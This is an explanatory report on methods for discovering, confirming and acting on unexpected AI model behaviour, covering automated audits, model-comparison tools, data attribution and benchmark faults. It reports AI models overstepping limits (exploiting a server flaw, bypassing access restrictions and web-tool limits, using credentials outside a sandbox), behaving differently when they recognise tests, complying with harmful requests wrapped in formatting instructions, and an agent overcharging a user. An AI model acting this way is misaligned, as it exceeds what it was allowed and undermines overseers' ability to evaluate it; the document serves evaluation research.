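A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually published with the model. Anthropic's cards include an automated audit much like Petri's, and Anthropic has used Petri itself to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge scores the sessions on roughly 30 dimensions.

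The audit is only one source of evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers reports from people inside and outside the company who tried the model, a review of training data, follow-up investigations that agents carried out on their own, and separate work on cheating and on actions that went beyond what users wanted.

A good audit result doesn't rule out unexpected behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations test a model's hacking ability, but they also revealed something about how it would act without permission.

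Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more cases like these. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

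Petri normally simulates websites and servers, so it couldn't have produced these events. It might have revealed the same tendencies on a simulated website, but only if a scenario had given the model a reason to use a link shortener, for example. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom similarly can't capture behaviour that depends on real files, services or people.

Once developers know about a behaviour, they can test for it on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

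Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the drop from 21% to 3.1% could therefore be due to the models recognising the test, though Help Net Security doesn't report how often they voiced suspicion in these scenarios.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment in which some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common in automated audits when Anthropic inhibited that model's recognition of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

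### Comparing two versions of a model

Evaluators don't have to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for if they have two versions of a model to compare. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find unintended changes after developers modify a model.

Their program first groups prompts by topic and has both versions answer them. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes one statement about how they differ, for example that the new version gives more warnings. A second language model scores how well a fresh answer fits the statement, without being shown which version wrote it. A statistical test then checks whether the scores differ between the two versions. The researchers correct for testing many statements, so that on average no more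 than about 5% of the accepted ones should be false alarms.

They first tried the method on differences they had created themselves by giving a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the program four times for each persona. In every run, at least one accepted statement described the persona, but this is a lenient standard because each run had up to 35 chances to succeed. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a matching statement.

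Nearly all the groups produced an accepted statement, so roughly a third of the accepted statements didn't match the persona. Most of them described related but less specific traits. A statement can therefore pass the statistical test and still describe the behaviour poorly.

The researchers then examined real changes to models, including reasoning distillation, which trains a model on another model's written reasoning, and knowledge editing, which changes specific facts a model has learned. The AUC in the table is the chance that the scores correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each version of the model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

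| Change | Source of prompts | Statements tested | Accepted, on average | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona (attitudes and traits) | 135 | 108 | 0.740 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD (stereotypes) | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 |
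| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 |

With an error rate of 5%, about five of the 108 accepted statements in the first row could be false alarms. The 41 accepted statements about knowledge editing are more surprising, because changing some facts needn't affect how a model discusses attitudes. But an AUC of 0.626 indicates only a small difference. Someone reading a few answers would probably miss it, and people still have to decide whether it matters.

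The 5% limit doesn't measure how many changes the program misses. The program looks for differences that appear across many answers. If the new version behaved differently in one answer out of 500, the average scores would hardly change.

### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) also compare two versions of a model, but they look at its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the training data and an earlier version. In the last training stage they examined, each example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one.

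For each test prompt that the two versions answer differently, the researchers subtract the activations for the old answer from those for the new one. This gives a vector $v_b$ that represents the change in behaviour. They do the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each training example $d$, which gives $v_d$, and calculate

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

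A score near 1 means the training example pushes the model in the same direction as the observed change, while a negative score means it pushes the opposite way. The program puts the scores for a random sample of prompts and training examples into a grid, then groups similar rows and columns.

The researchers saw several clusters in a grid based on 350 prompts and 350 training examples. One showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another that it gave longer replies to greetings like "Hi". A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier version of the model refused and the later version answered. Some of these showed that when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, the later version sometimes complied with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

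The later version gave harmful answers about 7% of the time when harmful requests included extra formatting instructions, while the earlier one almost never did. Standard safety tests would probably have missed this because they usually leave out such instructions.

The researchers tested their explanation by changing the training data. They ranked all 378,341 examples, removed 30,000 of the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Ranking the examples cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language-model judge, though neither figure includes retraining.

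The retraining test gives better evidence of a cause than most methods do, and nobody had specified the behaviour beforehand. But Xiao and Aranguri ran the test for only one behaviour, and it can't show how many others clustering missed. As with Hodoscope, a rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster. Evaluators also need the training data and an earlier version of the model, which outside institutes often don't have.

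### What people still have to do

OLMo 2's response to word limits is the strongest example here of a program helping people find a behaviour they hadn't named. With Petri and Bloom, people made most of the unexpected findings by reading the transcripts behind a high score or a failed check. Investigator agents are better at finding the conditions that trigger a known behaviour. This is still useful because evaluators may know that a model hallucinates but not which questions cause it to.

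These tools also change what evaluators spend their time on. In its advice on writing seeds, Anthropic says that "most of our time goes into generating a wide-ranging list" of possible behaviours and scenarios. This is one of the few published statements about how evaluators divide their time, but it describes one team's work on seeds and gives no hours. Such brainstorming also may not count as discovery, since it can name a behaviour that no model has shown yet.

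Anthropic's audit used 1,150 scenarios. If each takes half an hour to write, the set takes 575 hours, or more than 14 weeks for one person. A team that reuses the set for ten models spends about 58 hours per model on writing. If people also spend half an hour reading each of the 115 highest-scoring sessions (5% of 2,300), that adds about 58 hours per model. These times are guesses, but they suggest that writing scenarios could take as much time as reading the results.

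Evaluators who read only the highest-scoring sessions may miss behaviour that nobody thought to include in the judge's instructions, because the judge may give it a low score. As with ordinary logs, they can reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of the other sessions.

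## Confirming a finding, counting it and acting on it

An odd transcript is evidence about a single run, whether a person or a program found it. Suppose an agent has to add up a month's sales and save the total to a file. An evaluator reads a run in which the agent states the correct total but stops without saving it. The agent may tend to stop early, the folder may have been read-only, or the run may have been a fluke. The evaluator needs to know which before she asks anyone to change the product.

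### Running the task again

The easiest check is to repeat the task. If the agent leaves out the file in four of ten new runs, the failure wasn't a fluke, though the true rate on this task could be from 17% to 69%. If it saves the file all ten times, it could still fail in up to about a quarter of runs. The evaluator shouldn't count the original run, since she chose it because it failed.

Reruns are also comparable only if the same model answers each time, which isn't always true. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists practical problems met during 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could serve the same model at different levels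 of numerical precision from one call to the next. Some agents also failed silently when they hit a provider's request limit, and the benchmark marked their answers wrong.

### The model or the test

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for obstacles in the agent's environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package.

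| Benchmark | Failed runs with an obstacle | Successful runs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published results) | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Finding an obstacle in a failed run doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without it, since more than a quarter of the successful SciCode runs had one too. On AssistantBench, the rubric flagged only runs that ended without an answer. Such runs are very unlikely to succeed, so most of the gap between 56.4% and 2.3% follows from the rubric's definition. To establish what caused the failures, the researchers would have had to save each run's state at the point of failure, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they didn't have the resources to do. Meng and colleagues did a simpler version of this when they installed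 the missing packages and ran InterCode again.

Instructions can also conflict. When agents couldn't find the information, AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank, while those in the software around the agent were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote their reasons for not answering in the answer field, and the benchmark scored those reasons as wrong answers. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models guessed too much.

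The most expensive fault was in TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. Its official code includes an agent that receives worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues learned this from the logs after spending about $1,000 on runs with that agent, and they excluded its benchmark results.

For the sales report, the evaluator can try to save a file in the same folder herself. She should also check that the test passes when someone does the task properly and fails when nobody does anything. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates these checks for tasks that a language model builds from existing benchmarks. A program runs a reference solution and an agent that does nothing, then another model checks the task and its checker for faults.

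In 1,451 rounds of building, the runs ruled out 349 candidate tasks and the reading ruled out another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255 rounds, the checker tested for something that wasn't in the instructions, so an agent could follow them fully and still fail.

These figures probably overstate the number of bad tasks, because rejected candidates go back for repair and can fail again, and the model that reads them can be wrong. The tasks were also written by a model, not by benchmark designers. But nearly two thirds of the rejections came after the reference solution had passed, so a working solution is weak evidence that a test is fair.

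### Changing the task

If the agent saves the file after the evaluator rewords one sentence, the original wording may have been unclear. If it still doesn't save the file, she can change more of the task. She suspects that the agent treats the calculation as the end of the job. If she is right, it should also fail to save a file after searching a database or analysing a survey.

ProbeAgent tests explanations in this way. For each failed run, a language model identifies the wrong or missing action, the stage where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. The same agent attempts these tasks, and another model judges whether it makes the same mistake. For example, trying to save a file and failing is a different mistake from not trying to save it.

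Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations.

| Result | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three siblings, and the error recurs in two thirds or more | 20 |
| Weak | At least three siblings, and the error recurs in some but under two thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least three siblings, and the error recurs in none | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

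Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the standard for agent behaviour, and 51% described an error that never recurred. The model had read the whole failed run before writing each explanation, so most of them presumably sounded reasonable. A convincing explanation of one run is therefore poor evidence that the agent repeatedly makes the same error.

Some of the 48 may still be real. The program normally runs the agent three times on each task, so three siblings give nine runs in which the error could appear. An error that occurs in one run in five has a 13% chance of appearing in none of them, and one that occurs in one run in 20 has a 63% chance.

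Every task in the test also includes the suspected trigger, calculation. If the agent forgets to save files after every kind of work, the sibling tasks will seem to confirm that calculation is the trigger even though it is irrelevant. The evaluator could rule this out by adding a few tasks that require a file but no calculation.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and agent software in 347 generated environments and collected 1,244 explained failures, from which the program wrote 536 descriptions of failure modes. Two people compared 30 failures with the descriptions the program had assigned to them and with similar descriptions from other groups. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others.

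The descriptions are very specific. In a set of 961 failures, the program divided the 264 that a standard list would call "incomplete work" among 163 groups. This detail can help, because an agent that plans a step without taking it needs a different fix from one that fails to save its work. But the full collection has 565 groups for 1,244 failures, so at least 226 groups contain only one or two failures. A team would have to check whether those failures recur before treating them as failure modes. Only 119 explanations went through the sibling test, so most of the 536 descriptions probably rest on untested explanations.

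### From a finding to a rubric

Once the evaluator believes that the agent really stops early, she can write a rubric: "Present if the task calls for a file, the agent has what it needs to write one, and the run ends without an attempt." She then has to decide whether to count runs in which the agent prints the report in the chat or asks whether to save it. Because of criteria drift, she may well change her mind after reading more of them.

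Kapoor and colleagues began with simple questions about each benchmark and refined them until most were detailed decision rules. On AssistantBench, "tool use failure" came to mean at least two failed attempts in a row at the same navigation step, with no change of approach. On SciCode, it meant any error in calling a tool. The judge flagged 32.1% of failed runs on AssistantBench and 97.7% on SciCode, but because the definitions differ, these percentages can't be used to compare how well agents use tools on the two benchmarks. The judge also flagged every successful SciCode run, so the rubric couldn't help explain why other runs on that benchmark failed.

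### Checking the judge against people

A judge can flag runs by mistake and miss runs that contain the behaviour. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain the behaviour, and recall is the share of runs with the behaviour that the judge flags. In this invented example, people have read all 1,000 runs and know which ones contain the behaviour.

| | Agent stopped early | Agent didn't stop early | Total |
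|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge didn't flag it | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge's precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its recall is 45/60, or 75%. It agrees with people on 98% of runs, which sounds better than it is, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 94%. The flagged share, 5%, is also lower than the true rate of 6%. If the evaluator knows both precision and recall, she can correct for this:

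$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 5\% \times \frac{0.90}{0.75} = 6\%$$

Precision is much quicker to check than recall. At five minutes a run, the evaluator can read all 50 flagged runs in about four hours. To estimate recall, she has to look for misses among the other 950. Reading a random 200 of those would take nearly 17 hours and turn up about three misses, too few for a good estimate.

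Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, for the same reason.

| Benchmark | What the judge looked for | Flagged runs checked by people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Steps to verify a result | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | Broken instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

These are good results, but they cover only three of the 24 rubrics. Also, 31 correct flags out of 31 are still compatible with a true precision of about 91%. The description of the check lists SciCode as the third benchmark, but the results are for TAU-bench, so it isn't clear whether anyone checked a SciCode rubric. A second model agreed closely with the main judge on the AssistantBench rubric (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but both models could have missed the same runs.

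High precision is enough to show that a behaviour exists. On TAU-bench, one agent charged $2,010 to a user whose budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. A person can confirm this by reading one transcript. To say how often agents overcharge people, or that they rarely do, evaluators also need high recall.

### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

A confirmed behaviour is more useful if a team can test the next model for it. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, present a program that builds such tests from records of agents at work. A user describes the unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, for example that an agent retries a failed background job without reading the error log. The program then takes these steps:

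1. It picks or writes code that scans the records for signs of the behaviour.
2. A cheap language model reads the matches and confirms which of them really show it.
3. The program cuts each confirmed record just before the agent's bad decision.
4. The model under test writes the next turn.
5. Three judges score that turn from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

Nobody has to rebuild the original tools or databases, because the program doesn't carry out the new turn.

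The records came from 252,557 sessions with Claude Code and with OpenClaw, an agent used for tasks such as messages and scheduling. The researchers set aside 20,000 sessions for discovery. Language models listed possible bad behaviours in these sessions and grouped them. People then chose recurring behaviours that code could find. The final evaluation covers 28 families of these behaviours. From the remaining sessions, the program built 107 test sets with 4,125 test cases.

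It scanned an average of 128,297 sessions per successful request and passed 706 candidates to the language model. A person would need about 59 hours to read those candidates at five minutes each. It also built tests for eight of nine behaviours outside its prepared list, in five cases only after revising its search. This suggests that a team could use it for a newly discovered behaviour, though nine requests is a small sample.

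Two people checked each of 100 test cases, and in 84 both agreed that the original agent had shown the behaviour. On those 84, the judges' pass or fail decisions matched people's 81.0% of the time, about as often as the people matched each other. The judges tended to give higher scores than people did.

Nine recent models passed only 26.7% of the tests on average. Min and colleagues classified 38.1% of the failed responses as repeating the original mistake, and 57.0% as avoiding it without handling the situation well enough. So the models repeated the mistake in roughly 28% of all responses. That isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because every test starts from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong.

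Grading only one turn may also be unfair to a model that plans first. Responses that began with a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same situations. A model that writes "read the error log" on its list and would read the log in the next turn has done nothing wrong, but the test ends before that turn. The researchers don't claim that planning causes failure, only that the two are associated.

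TraceDance can handle only behaviours that leave signs for code to find. A repeated command does, while a patronising tone probably doesn't.

### When nobody knows what to fix

A team that has confirmed and counted a failure may still not know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had experienced this results-actionability gap. Many products combine a model with a prompt, settings and a retrieval system that finds documents for the model to use. Any of these, or a combination of them, could cause a wrong answer.

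One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. Another, who had many settings to choose from, asked, "Which dials do I change?" A team that couldn't isolate its problems sometimes found it easier to start over.

Some of these difficulties are more about management than diagnosis. One participant asked what her team would do if only half of a product's answers were properly based on its source documents. The best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody answered when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. Even if the team had known the cause, it would still have had to decide what score was unacceptable. Another participant described problems found so late that the company released the product anyway and never fixed them.

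When the problem is technical, a few controlled comparisons can narrow down the cause. Suppose a company chatbot gives the wrong hotel allowance in 40% of runs.

| Test | If most answers become correct |
|---|---|
| Give the model the right passage by hand | Retrieval was probably at fault |
| Keep that passage and rewrite the prompt | The prompt was probably at fault |
| Keep the passage and the old prompt, and change the model | The old model probably handled them badly |

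If the error rate drops from 40% to 5%, about 20 runs of each version will usually reveal the difference. If it drops only to 30%, the team needs about 350 runs of each.

van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies. The first is to plan evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could adjust. This would have helped with the unanswered question about bad scores, provided the team also agreed on a limit.

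They also recommend keeping a shared record of odd outputs and attempted fixes, and reviewing it in a 30-minute meeting each week. One team said its records had saved it weeks of work. Experts should explain why an output is wrong as well as marking it wrong.

The remaining strategy is to change one thing at a time, note the effect and then keep or reverse the change. This makes causes easier to trace, but it can fail when components interact, and the researchers consider such interactions typical of these products. For example, a new prompt alone might reduce errors from 40% to 39%, a new retrieval system alone to 38%, and the two together to 10%. A team that reverses each change before trying the next would miss the improvement from combining them.

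The researchers based these strategies on related work and on what the more successful teams told them, but didn't test the strategies. They seem sensible and take little effort, though those teams may have succeeded for other reasons, such as having a simpler product.

### Keeping failures as tests

Teams can also add each failure to a permanent set of tests. The five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* mostly kept informal collections, including irrelevant questions for a banking chatbot and requests that might lead a product to mention its client's competitors. New problems kept appearing once people used the products, and the teams usually responded by editing the prompt. One practitioner said that for two months, all they did was "tweak and tune prompts."

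The researchers built a tool for developing a prompt and its tests together. Suppose a small online community wants a moderation program that allows friendly teasing. The tool suggests messages that the current prompt might handle badly and shows the model's decisions. When a decision is wrong, the user explains why, and the tool generates similar messages for the user to label. The labelled messages go into the test set and help the user revise the prompt. A judge that has seen the user's labels then compares the results of the old and new prompts.

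In a controlled study with 16 people, using the tool rather than a simpler version led to more detailed prompts, larger test sets and greater user satisfaction. The model's behaviour also changed more consistently. These gains are useful, but a lab study can't show whether a team stops rediscovering old failures over months of work.

A team that reruns its stored tests after each change will see an old failure before a customer does, which should prevent some repeated discovery. Stored tests work less well for intermittent failures. If an agent forgets to save a file in 5% of runs, a test that runs once after each change will usually miss the problem. An agent might also pass the stored test and fail a slightly different one, so including the similar messages is a good precaution. If the community later changes its mind about teasing, someone has to relabel the old examples.

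### Sharing tests and transcripts

A private test set helps only the team that owns it. Transluce, which makes Docent, argues for public infrastructure that many groups could use to measure how models behave. It points out that developers' own reports use different methods and often cover only one company's models, and that new models arrive too quickly for individual outside evaluators to keep up.

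Under this proposal, outsiders could read the transcripts behind a published figure, notice behaviours the original team missed and write rubrics for them. They could also challenge a rubric or run the test under changed conditions. Specialists could add situations from their own field, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis. With interchangeable parts, someone who invents a discovery method could try it on old transcripts without paying to run the agents again.

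This would address several of the weaknesses above. For example, Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, but other people could do so because the team has published all its agents' logs. These contain 2.5 billion tokens, far more than one group could read.

Some researchers can't share all their data. Min and colleagues removed identifying details from their sessions but don't release them, so outsiders can't rebuild the exact tests. Public collections may therefore consist largely of benchmark runs and simulated users, and leave out sessions with real customers.

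Evaluations are also expensive to run. The runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, and the team skipped one model on one benchmark because that alone would have cost about $20,000. For most evaluations, the team could afford only a single run, without error margins. A public service would face such costs with every new model, and would also have to repair faulty tests and check judges. Transluce would probably benefit if more people used shared tools.

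Public tests can also lose their value. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench came across an answer online, in a public copy of the dataset or in a research paper. In some of these, the agent noticed the answer and carried on without it, but evaluators can't rely on that. Developers might also train their models on published tests, on purpose or by accident. The organisers could keep new tests private for a while, but until they published them, outsiders would have to trust results they couldn't check.
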